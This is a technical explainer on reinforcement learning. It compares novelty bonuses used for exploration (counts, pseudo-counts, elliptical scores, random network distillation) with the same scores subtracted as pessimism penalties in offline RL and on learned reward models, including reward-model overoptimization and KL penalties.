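# Novelty bonuses in exploration and novelty penalties on learned rewards: what changes when the sign is reversed

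## One uncertainty score, added or subtracted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to collect more reward in future. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns more reward for being off when the room is warm and, over many tries, settles on a sensible rule. Each reward covers only one step, so to plan further ahead, many agents also estimate value, the total reward they can expect from taking an action in a given state and carrying on from there.

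Designers often give the agent a novelty score in addition to the reward. The score is low for inputs similar to the reference data and high for unfamiliar ones. Adding it to the reward creates a bonus that draws the agent towards unfamiliar inputs, while subtracting it from a reward or value estimate creates a penalty that keeps the policy away from them. In both cases novelty is a proxy for uncertainty, because an estimate based on few similar cases deserves less trust.

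### Why an exploring agent needs a bonus

An agent that always repeats whatever has worked best so far can get stuck. One unlucky first try may stop it from ever taking a good action again, and where rewards are rare it may never find any. The usual remedy is to give the agent a bonus for trying what it does not know. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest version, in which the bonus is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken this action in this state. The bonus after four tries is half of what it was after one, and after a hundred it is a tenth, so the real reward gradually comes to dominate.

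Theorists call this optimism because the agent acts as if the true value were at the upper end of its plausible range. The agent can risk this because, if it overrates an action, it will take the action, receive less reward than expected and lower its estimate. Rezaeifar and colleagues describe online learning as self-correcting for this reason.

Offline reinforcement learning removes that correction, because the learner must produce a policy from a fixed dataset, such as health records or logs of human driving, with no further interaction. No such dataset contains every action in every state, so the network that estimates values has to extrapolate, and some of its estimates come out too high. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick overestimated actions. The learning rule also uses the estimated value of the next state in the target for the current one,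 so an overestimate in one state inflates the estimates for the states that lead to it.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show that the trouble arises even in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and a handful of options. It therefore doesn't depend on neural networks or sequences of actions. In their version, the noise in a single reward has variance 1, so the average of n rewards has variance 1/n. Suppose every option is really worth zero. Each average is an unbiased estimate, but the highest will usually be above zero, and an option tried only once has a good chance of being the highest because its average varies most. A learner that picks the option with the highest average therefore tends to choose an option *because* it has little data.

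### Two options and one score

For example, a bandit might have two options with rewards between 0 and 1. Option A has averaged 0.60 over 100 trials, and option B has averaged 0.65 over 4. Each option's uncertainty score is 0.5 divided by the square root of its number of trials. A reward between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so this score is the largest standard error the average could have.

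| Option | Trials | Average reward | Score | Average plus score | Average minus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| B | 4 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Adding the score puts B ahead and subtracting it puts A ahead, although the data and the score are the same in both columns. B's lead of 0.05 is weak evidence because it is about a fifth of the standard error of the difference.

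The right choice depends on whether the learner can keep trying the options. Suppose A's true average is 0.60 and B's is 0.50. A learner that can run more trials and adds the uncertainty score will choose B at first. If B's observed average has fallen to 0.50 by its twelfth trial, B's total is just over 0.64 and A's is 0.65, so the learner returns to A after losing about 0.10 on each of eight trials. A learner that has only the table can't run more trials to correct its estimate. If it ignores the counts and picks B, it loses 0.10 every time anyone uses its policy.

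Subtracting uncertainty can also lead to the wrong choice. If B is really worth 0.80, the cautious learner loses 0.20 each time it chooses A instead, and nothing in its dataset will ever reveal the loss. With B's average unchanged at 0.65, the learner would need more than 25 trials of B before it preferred B to A. Acting on the lower end of the plausible range is called pessimism, and it protects against choosing an overestimated option at the risk of passing up a better one.

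The size of the constant also matters. If it were below 0.125 instead of 0.5, B would still lead after subtraction. A bonus of any size favours B, because B already leads.

### What more data can remove

The score in the table falls as trials accumulate, but the next reward from A remains unpredictable. A count-based score tracks only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data removes in the textbook account. The rewards also have aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the thing itself. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of training data allows a better forecast than a 50% chance of heads. After 10,000 trials of A, the score would be 0.005, but individual rewards would vary as much as before.

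The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that it holds only within a given model of the problem, and that the same uncertainty may count as chance under one model and ignorance under another. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, also challenges the textbook account, using a small example. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, a hidden bit fixes the label. Uncertainty about that bit is epistemic, but data from the first region carry no information about it, so the uncertainty stays at its maximum however many examples the learner sees there. A single observation from the second region removes it entirely.

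An offline learner is often at least partly in this position. A bonus would resolve the uncertainty by sending an agent into the second region. A penalty keeps the policy out, so the uncertainty remains. This is sensible if nobody can collect data there, but wasteful otherwise.

### Reward models, and how optimization breaks them

Language models have made the same problem more common. No environment supplies a reward for a helpful answer, so developers have to build one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect human preferences between pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores a response to a prompt. Finally they train the language model to produce responses that score well. RLHF is now one of several stages in training such models, as Lambert notes, and in its standard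 form it is simpler than most reinforcement learning because each episode consists of one prompt and one response.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between the two responses' rewards. Under this assumption, a person prefers a response whose reward is higher by 1 about 73% of the time, and equal rewards give an even split. Like an offline learner's dataset, the comparisons used for training are incomplete, covering only some of the responses a language model could produce.

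A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which skips the last stage of training. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This has the same problem as the bandit above, except that the errors come from the reward model instead of small samples. The larger N is, the more likely it is that a response wins because of an error in its score.

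*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when responses are optimized against a learned reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called reward overoptimization.

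They measured how far optimization had gone by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. This is the average, over responses from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the initial one. For best-of-N they computed it as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 for a thousand samples. The gold score under best-of-N followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. By this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

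Random error alone does not explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise, in proportion to the noise's variance, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but keeps rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks these assumptions or some other mechanism is at work. One possible explanation is that the reward model errs more on responses unlike its training data, and that hard optimization finds those responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives this explanation for best-of-N. It is the one that would make a novelty score useful, because the score could then help identify responses with larger errors.

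The standard defence is a KL penalty. Developers maximize the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β (a different constant from the one above) sets the strength of the penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence. They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

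The safe amount of divergence depends on how much the reward model has learned. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a ceiling on the achievable gain for a stylized problem with normally distributed rewards. The ceiling grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more divergence does not raise the ceiling. The implied divergence budget grows very slowly with M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, adds only about 6 to log M. The measured peaks fitted the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy reward model.

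A KL penalty and a novelty penalty are easy to confuse because both keep a policy close to something familiar. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, regardless of where the reward model is reliable. A novelty penalty measures how far each response lies from the reference data, ideally the data used to train the reward model. A response that the starting policy would rarely produce, but of a kind that annotators often judged, could receive a large KL penalty and a small novelty penalty.

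### From bonus to penalty

Jin and colleagues write that their penalty "simply flips the sign of the bonus function" used for online exploration. They support it with a proof for learners whose penalty reliably bounds the error of their estimates. Rezaeifar and colleagues named the approach anti-exploration and used it to build an offline agent for simulated robots. Yu and colleagues applied it to reward models and best-of-N. They call their version caution, the reverse of curiosity, and rank each response by its reward minus a constant times an uncertainty score.

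Early results suggested that a score that works well as a bonus may not work well as a penalty. Random network distillation, which scores novelty by the error of a network trained to imitate a fixed random one, was developed for exploration. Rezaeifar and colleagues found that it performed poorly when they subtracted it, so they chose another score. Yu and colleagues got their results with a score closely related to random network distillation.

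The sign also affects what data is collected, which the formula does not show. A bonus sends the agent to inputs with high scores, and the visits produce new evidence. A penalty steers the policy away from those inputs, so no new evidence about them arrives unless somebody collects it separately. Errors in the score therefore have different consequences under each sign. If the score rates a familiar input as new, a bonus makes the agent waste some visits, while a penalty can rule out a good response for as long as the penalty stays in place. If the score rates an unfamiliar input as familiar, an agent exploring with a bonus misses a discovery, while a penalty lets through an input on which the reward model may be wrong.

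Exploration bonuses also have two well-known faults. Some attract agents to pure noise, which stays unpredictable however often the agent looks at it, and most fade with repeated visits. It is not obvious which properties of a bonus remain when it is subtracted as a penalty, or whether each fault becomes worse, milder, different or no longer a fault.

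## Counts, pseudo-counts and elliptical scores

The score in the two-option example, 0.5/√n, was a standard error, the typical size of the error in an average of n rewards. A guarantee about a learner needs a larger margin, one that the error rarely exceeds, and the count bonus comes from such a margin. Pseudo-counts and elliptical scores extend the count bonus to inputs that never repeat exactly. Each has its own criterion for when two inputs are similar, and a penalty that uses the score also depends on that criterion.

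### From a count to an error bar

Hoeffding's inequality supplies the margin. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that their average lies at least t away from the true mean is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability δ and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and t is about 1.36/√n, which is 0.68 after 4 trials and 0.14 after 100. Option A's interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.74, while option B's covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

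Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, built an exploration method on this idea for problems with many states. Their algorithm records how often the agent has taken each action in each state, the average reward it received and which states followed. It plans as though each of these average rewards were larger by β/√n. Because the bonus is included in planning, a rarely tried action also raises the estimated value of the states that lead to it, so the agent will travel to try it. They proved that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent acts clearly worse than optimally grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

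Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018), in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, give the constant as

β = √(ln(2SAm/δ) / 2) / (1 − γ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, m is the maximum number of samples the algorithm uses for each state-action pair, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. This is Hoeffding's margin with two changes. A discounted sum of rewards can reach 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1, which multiplies the margin by that factor. The margin must also hold for every state, action and count at once, so each case gets only a small share of δ.

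With 1,000 states, 10 actions, m = 100, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, β is about 296. According to Ali Taïga and colleagues, Strehl and Littman used values between 0.01 and 0.05 in their experiments. A constant that makes an agent explore well can therefore be thousands of times smaller than one that provably covers the error. A tuned bonus reused as a penalty keeps this small constant, which the proof does not cover.

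The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports a theorem by Kolter and Ng that for any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n, such as one proportional to 1/n, there is some problem on which the learner has a substantial chance of never becoming near-optimal. The error of an average shrinks as 1/√n, so a faster-shrinking bonus eventually becomes smaller than that error, and the learner may never return to a good action that had unlucky early rewards. A penalty that shrinks too fast also becomes smaller than the error it is supposed to cover.

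Some bonuses use more than the count. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a "Bernstein-style" bonus, which replaces the full range of possible values with the estimated variance of the next state's value and adds a smaller term proportional to 1/n. Two actions with equal counts then receive different bonuses if the next state's value varies more for one of them. This gives tighter margins, but the bonus then depends on randomness in the outcome as well as novelty.

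A table of counts treats two inputs as similar only if they are identical under the chosen definition of a state. As *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, all unvisited states have the same count and so get the same bonus. A penalty based on such a table would therefore be the same for a near-copy of a familiar input as for a bizarre one. Almost every long response from a language model is new word for word, so almost all the counts would be zero. The penalty would then be useless, because subtracting the same amount from every response leaves their ranking unchanged.

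### Counting groups of inputs

One remedy that takes little compute is to count how often each group of inputs occurs. *#Exploration* (2016) does this with SimHash, which multiplies an input's feature vector by a fixed random matrix with k rows and keeps only the signs of the k results. Inputs with the same string of signs share a count. *CDE* (2025) used the method to encourage exploration in language models. It hashes the model's last-layer states for a prompt and response, and adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the count for their group.

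SimHash measures similarity by angle. Two vectors 10 degrees apart agree on any one sign with probability 17/18, so they share a 16-bit code about 40% of the time and a 64-bit code less than 3% of the time. The designer therefore controls how coarse the groups are by choosing the code length k, and which differences affect the angle by choosing the features. *#Exploration* notes that performance depends strongly on the hash function.

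### Counts from a density model

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derived counts from a density model, which assigns a probability to every input and updates it as data arrive. Let p be the probability of an input now, and p′ its probability after one more sighting. In a plain table of frequencies, with N sightings among n observations, p = N/n and p′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues impose the same two equations on any density model and treat N and n as unknowns. Substituting N = pn into the second equation gives n = (1 − p′)/(p′ − p), and therefore

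N = p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p).

This N is the pseudo-count. If an input has turned up once in 50 observations, a frequency table has p = 1/50 and p′ = 2/51, and the formula returns the actual counts, n = 50 and N = 1. A model that generalizes from similar inputs might start at p = 0.02 but rise only to 0.025, which gives n = 195 and N = 3.9. Both models assign the input the same initial probability, but one more sighting nearly doubles the first model's estimate and raises the second's by only a quarter. The second model therefore behaves as if the input had already appeared about four times.

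The formula needs p′ to be larger than p. Bellemare and colleagues call a density model learning-positive if another sighting of an input never lowers its probability. If p fell from 0.02 to 0.019, the pseudo-count would be about −20, an impossible count. If p did not change, the pseudo-count would be infinite and the novelty score zero. A penalty based on that score would then disappear, whether the model had already learned the input well or had stopped learning.

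The theory also requires the model's learning rate to decay roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of observations so far. Suppose that after each observation, a simple model moves all its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards what it has just seen. One more sighting of an input with probability p gives p′ = p + α(1 − p), and the pseudo-count is p(1 − α)/α. If α is 1/(n + 1), this equals pn, the ordinary count. If α stays at 0.001, it equals 999p throughout training. An input that makes up 1% of the data then has a pseudo-count of about 10 whether the agent has seen it a hundred times or a hundred thousand. The bonus would never fade, and with a penalty, a familiar input would still be penalized as if it were fairly new.

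Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, met this problem when they switched to PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts an image pixel by pixel. It trained most robustly at a constant learning rate of 0.001, so they kept that rate and applied the decay to the prediction gain, log p′ − log p, from which the pseudo-count is approximately 1/(e^gain − 1). They multiplied each gain by 0.1/√n, where n is here the number of model updates, and set negative gains to zero because it is hard to keep a neural network learning-positive.

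In the example where p rises from 0.02 to 0.025, the approximation gives a pseudo-count of 4 without the multiplier and about 4,500 with it after 10,000 updates. The multiplier depends only on how long the model has trained, so it reduces the measured novelty of a new image by the same factor as that of an old one. That may be acceptable in an explorer, but a penalty with the same correction would register less novelty the longer the density model trained.

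With pseudo-counts, the density model determines which states are similar. Bellemare and colleagues used a model called CTS on video-game images shrunk to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey. CTS predicts each pixel from a few neighbours, mostly above and to the left, so images are similar if they contain the same local patterns in the same places.

In a test on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the chicken alternately waited and walked for 250,000 frames at a time. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, although it stayed well below the true total of 1,285. It also rose a little during a period when the chicken only waited, because waiting and arriving look partly alike. A novelty penalty based on such counts could therefore be too small for a state that resembles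 familiar ones in ways unrelated to the reward model's reliability.

Ali Taïga and colleagues analysed errors in pseudo-counts more formally. They found that a density model implicitly groups states, as a hash code does explicitly. They also found that underestimating the counts only slows exploration, but overestimating them can make it fail.

### What the bonuses achieved on Atari

Pseudo-counts became known through the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and return to a door, and most earlier agents scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues added a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count, to a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates values with a neural network. The bonus is 0.5 for a new image and about 0.05 for an image with a pseudo-count of 1. After 50 million frames, the agent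 with the bonus had seen 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, compared with 2 for an agent without it. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames.

They also compared three bonuses derived from the density model, using a different learning algorithm, A3C, on 60 games. After 50 million frames the three performed equally well. After 200 million, 1/√N was ahead of the prediction gain, and 1/N did poorly, which fits Kolter and Ng's theorem. On Montezuma's Revenge itself, A3C with the bonus averaged only 143 points, or 1,127 if losing a life did not end the episode, so the bonus alone evidently did not produce the large gains.

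Ostrovski and colleagues attribute part of the DQN agents' success to learning from the total reward of whole episodes as well as from the one-step estimates that a standard DQN uses. In the hardest games, neither this change nor the bonus helped much by itself, but together they led to rapid progress. Their explanation is that the bonus fades quickly, so the agent has to learn from it faster than one-step updates allow.

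The table gives the highest scores they report for seven hard games with rare rewards. The scores for the two bonus agents are averages over three runs of 150 million frames, and the DQN scores come from earlier work.

| Game | DQN, no bonus | DQN with CTS bonus | DQN with PixelCNN bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 3,706 | 2,514 |
| Private Eye | 147 | 8,359 | 15,807 |
| Venture | 163 | 82 | 1,356 |
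| Gravitar | 473 | 498 | 859 |
| Solaris | 3,483 | 2,864 | 5,502 |
| Freeway | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Pitfall! | −286 | 0 | 0 |

PixelCNN did better than CTS on four of the seven games and worse on Montezuma's Revenge, so the choice of density model had a large effect. The two bonus agents also learned from whole episodes, so the bonus accounts for only part of their improvement over plain DQN.

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed most such differences. They gave every bonus to the same agent, Rainbow (a stronger descendant of DQN), trained it for 200 million frames, and tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. On that game, the CTS pseudo-count reached about 5,000 points and matched newer bonuses. On the other hard games, the bonuses showed no visible advantage over ε-greedy exploration, in which the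 agent occasionally takes a random action. On Gravitar, ε-greedy did significantly better.

The benchmark also covered five games that researchers traditionally use for tuning, four of which need little exploration. Pseudo-counts lowered the score on all of them except Seaquest. Tuning on a single game may have made the bonuses less effective on the others, but anyone who applied them to new games without retuning would have faced the same problem. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier progress on hard games came from better learning algorithms.

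These results are about agents and give little evidence of whether a pseudo-count is accurate for any particular image. An explorer can succeed with a rough score that is high in enough of the right places, but a penalty has to be high on the specific inputs an optimizer finds.

### The elliptical score

An elliptical score starts from a model of the reward instead of a model of the data. Suppose that each input has a feature vector φ, and that its reward is a weighted sum of the features plus independent noise with variance σ². A learner estimates the weights by least squares. Let Λ be the sum of φφᵀ over all the reference inputs, a matrix that records how much data lies in each direction. The error in the estimated weights is Λ⁻¹ times the sum of each reference input's features multiplied by its noise. The covariance of that error is σ²Λ⁻¹ΛΛ⁻¹, which simplifies to σ²Λ⁻¹. The predicted reward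 of a new input φ therefore has a standard error of σ times

√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

and this square root is the elliptical score. Inputs with equal scores lie on an ellipse, or its equivalent in higher dimensions. In practice, researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Λ so that the inverse exists even when some directions have no data.

Counts are a special case. With one-hot features, each possible input has its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that input and 0 for all others. Λ is then a diagonal matrix of counts, and an input seen N times has a score of 1/√N. For the two-option example, Λ = diag(100, 4) and the scores are 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. Multiplying by the largest possible σ, 0.5, gives 0.05 and 0.25, which match the scores in the earlier table.

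With other features, the score depends on both direction and length. Let Λ = diag(100, 1), which means the reference data cover the first direction well and the second hardly at all. The input (1, 0) scores √(1/100) = 0.1, and (0, 1) scores 1. But (10, 0) also scores √(100/100) = 1, so a long vector in a familiar direction can score as high as a short one in an unfamiliar direction. This is correct for a linear model, because an error in a weight has ten times the effect on the prediction when the feature is ten times as large. It is misleading if length reflects something harmless, since a penalty would then rule out good inputs. Scaling every vector to length 1 would reduce the score of (10, 0) to 0.1, but it would also hide real extrapolation. SimHash already ignores length, because multiplying a vector by ten changes none of the signs used in its hash.

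The elliptical score can also miss novelty. Suppose the reference data contain (1, 0) a hundred times and (0, 1) a hundred times, but never (1, 1). The score for (1, 1) is then √(2/100), or about 0.14, only a little above the 0.1 for each familiar input. This low score is reasonable for a linear model, which assumes that the effects of the two features add up. If the features interact, as politeness and a false claim might in a response, the prediction can be badly wrong even though the score is low.

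How well counting works therefore depends on the features counted. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows this in MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games. The observations include a clock, so no two in an episode are identical, and an existing method that counted whole observations failed completely. Counting only the agent's position solved a task with several rooms but failed on another task, Freeze, while counting only the game's text messages did the reverse.

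Instead of choosing features by hand, Henaff and colleagues trained a network to predict the agent's action from the observations before and after it, then used the network's internal features in an elliptical bonus. These features tend to leave out whatever the agent can't influence, including the clock. Their method, E3B, set a new best result across 16 MiniHack tasks. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that, for simple navigation, E3B's bonus comes close to a count of positions within the episode. E3B omits the square root, so with one-hot features it gives 1/N instead of 1/√N. Anyone subtracting the bonus as an error margin would need to restore the root.

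Features that suit exploration may be wrong for a penalty, since something the agent can't influence may still affect whether a reward estimate is reliable. If the reward model ends in a linear layer, the activations that feed into that layer are an obvious alternative. The derivation then covers errors in that layer's weights but not errors in earlier layers. If a strange response and an ordinary one produce the same activations, they get the same score.

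### Counting with coin flips

In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) estimate counts without a density model. Each time the agent visits a state, the method flips several fair coins and stores the results as a list of +1s and −1s. A network then learns to predict the list from the state. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is the average of all the lists stored for that state. After n visits, each entry in that average has an expected square of 1/n. The mean of the network's squared outputs therefore estimates 1/n, and its square root is the count bonus.

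For a linear network without regularization, the expected square is exactly φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, the square of the elliptical score. A deep network learns its own features, so its architecture and training determine which states count as similar. The method also works with ordinary batch training, while pseudo-counts from a density model require exactly one update per visit. In image-based versions of two small grid games, where the true counts are known, Lobel and colleagues recovered those counts, while the earlier pseudo-count methods did not. This comparison measures the accuracy of the novelty score, which matters more for a penalty than a high game score does.

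*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses coin flips to estimate counts of prompts and responses during RLHF and adds the result as a bonus. It describes density models as impractical in this setting.

Lobel and colleagues also report that the network's output tends to be close to zero for a state very different from all the training data, as if the agent had seen that state countless times. This weakness would matter more with a minus sign, because the penalty would be small for the states that should be penalized most. Lobel and colleagues counter this by adding the output of a second network, whose random weights never change, and they scale that output so that its average square is 1. If the trained part outputs zero on a new state, the total then corresponds to a pseudo-count of about 1. For states in the data, the trained part gradually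 learns to cancel the random one.

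## Random network distillation

Lobel and colleagues used a fixed random network to keep their score high on states unlike the training data. Random network distillation (RND) uses such a network to produce the whole score. It trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and never change, and uses the remaining error as the novelty score. The method needs no density model or visit counts, so it is easy to use, but its score has no fixed meaning comparable to 1/√n.

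### Imitating a fixed random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method as an exploration bonus. The target network f turns an observation x into a list of numbers. Gradient descent trains a second network, the predictor f̂, to reduce the squared distance ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² on the observations the agent has collected. That distance is also the bonus. The target's outputs have no meaning of their own and serve only as values for the predictor to match. The predictor can learn to match them where it has had enough similar examples, and the error should be larger elsewhere.

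Burda and colleagues normalize both the inputs and the bonus. The target network can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, so if they vary too little, its outputs barely vary and carry little information. They therefore subtract the running mean from each input dimension, divide by the running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They also divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the total bonus the agent collects, because raw errors differ greatly between games and over time.

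Both steps can cause problems when the score is subtracted as a penalty. After clipping, a value 6 standard deviations from the mean is the same as one 60 away, so a policy could move further out in that dimension at no extra penalty. Dividing by a running estimate also changes the scale of the score during training, but a penalty meant as an error margin needs a stable scale relative to the reward.

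Burda and colleagues first tested the score on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but not the total number of images, and measured its error on unseen images of the other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, which is how a novelty score should behave.

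The main results came from Atari games. The agent used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, and estimated the future game reward and the future bonus separately. The bonus estimate could then continue past the end of a game, so dying did not cut the agent off from later discoveries. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents that received only the bonus consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms, and one run found 21. The table shows the average final scores when the agent received both the bonus and the game reward.

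| Game | PPO, no bonus | PPO with RND bonus | Earlier best | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,813 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

The bonus made a large difference on the first three games and little or none on the others. The comparison with plain PPO is more informative than the one with the pseudo-count agents, because most of these experiments ran for nearly 2 billion frames and the pseudo-count agents had at most 150 million. With 1,024 parallel copies of Montezuma's Revenge and about 16 billion frames, the average score rose to 10,070. In a smaller but longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once, with a best score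 of 17,500.

Once the agent had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Subtracting the same score would steer a policy away from them.

### What else can cause an error

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction error may be high:

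1. The predictor has seen too few similar examples.
2. The correct answer is partly random.
3. The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too limited to represent the answer.
4. Training fails to find a good predictor, although one exists.

A predictor's error can be high because it has seen few similar inputs, because its target is random, because it can't represent the target, or because training failed to find the best weights. Only the first of these is novelty. Random network distillation (RND) is designed to remove the second, which causes the noisy-TV problem, by using a target that always gives the same output for the same input. It also removes the third if the target and predictor have the same architecture, since some setting of the predictor's weights would then match the target exactly. The fourth remains, and when the error is used as a penalty, it makes an input count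 as unfamiliar even though the learned reward is reliable there.

Randomness, a limited predictor and failed training all make the score higher than the input's novelty warrants. A penalty is more vulnerable to the opposite mistake, where an unfamiliar input gets a low score. Burda and colleagues discuss this only as an objection that a sufficiently powerful training method might find a predictor that matches the target on every input, including inputs unlike anything in the data. The score would then be zero everywhere. They reply that ordinary gradient training does not generalize in this way, and cite their MNIST test as evidence. In that test, the error on a digit depends on how many examples of it the predictor has seen, but the test covers only one kind of unfamiliar input.

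### Why the error can stand for uncertainty

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of networks with different random starting weights on the same data. Their predictions agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. Burda and colleagues connect RND to a version that Osband and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which each ensemble member is the sum of a trained network and a fixed random one, and training fits the sum to the labels. If every label is zero, the trained network has to learn the negative of the random one, which is the same task as imitating it with the sign reversed. Each output of an RND network then acts like one ensemble member, and the average squared error estimates how much the members' predictions differ. Ciosek and colleagues suggested in 2019 that RND could also replace ensembles in supervised learning, according to *Exploration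 and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024).

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, turned this analogy into a theorem for infinitely wide networks. In that limit, training becomes simple enough to solve exactly. Let X be the training inputs, Y their labels and f₀ the random function that a network computes before training. After training, it computes

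f(x) = f₀(x) + w(x)·(Y − f₀(X)),

where w(x) is a list of weights that specify how strongly each training input affects the prediction at x. These weights are the same for every member of an ensemble. The starting functions average out to zero, so the ensemble's mean prediction is w(x)·Y, and each member deviates from it by f₀(x) − w(x)·f₀(X).

For RND, let e₀ be the difference between the predictor and the target before training. The same mathematics gives a final error of e₀(x) − w(x)·e₀(X), which has the same form as the ensemble deviation. Its variance is twice as large because e₀ combines two independent random functions, the predictor's and the target's. Zanger and colleagues prove that half the average squared error over K outputs has exactly the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. The squared error therefore corresponds to a variance, so the error margin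 to subtract should be based on its square root.

The labels Y drop out of the formula, so the score depends only on where the training inputs are. It can't reflect annotators' disagreements or labelling mistakes. The final error on a training input is exactly zero, whether that input appeared once or a thousand times. Where the training data have little influence, w(x) is close to zero and the error stays near its random starting value.

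That starting value may happen to be small. According to the theorem, with K outputs, the score at a given input varies across random initializations like an average of K squared normal variables. With two outputs, about one initialization in ten would give an unfamiliar input less than a tenth of its expected score. With 64 outputs this would almost never happen, and the score would typically deviate from its expected value by about 18%. A policy trained against a penalty may exploit these low scores, so a penalty needs many outputs more than a bonus does.

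Zanger and colleagues also designed a different target, built from the predictor's own gradients. With this target, the errors follow the spread of an exact Bayesian posterior for an infinitely wide network. In a small test with 10 training points and 5,000 test points, the gap between RND errors and ensemble variance shrank as the networks got wider, for both the standard and the Bayesian version. It is still unknown how closely the two match at ordinary widths, where networks learn new features during training.

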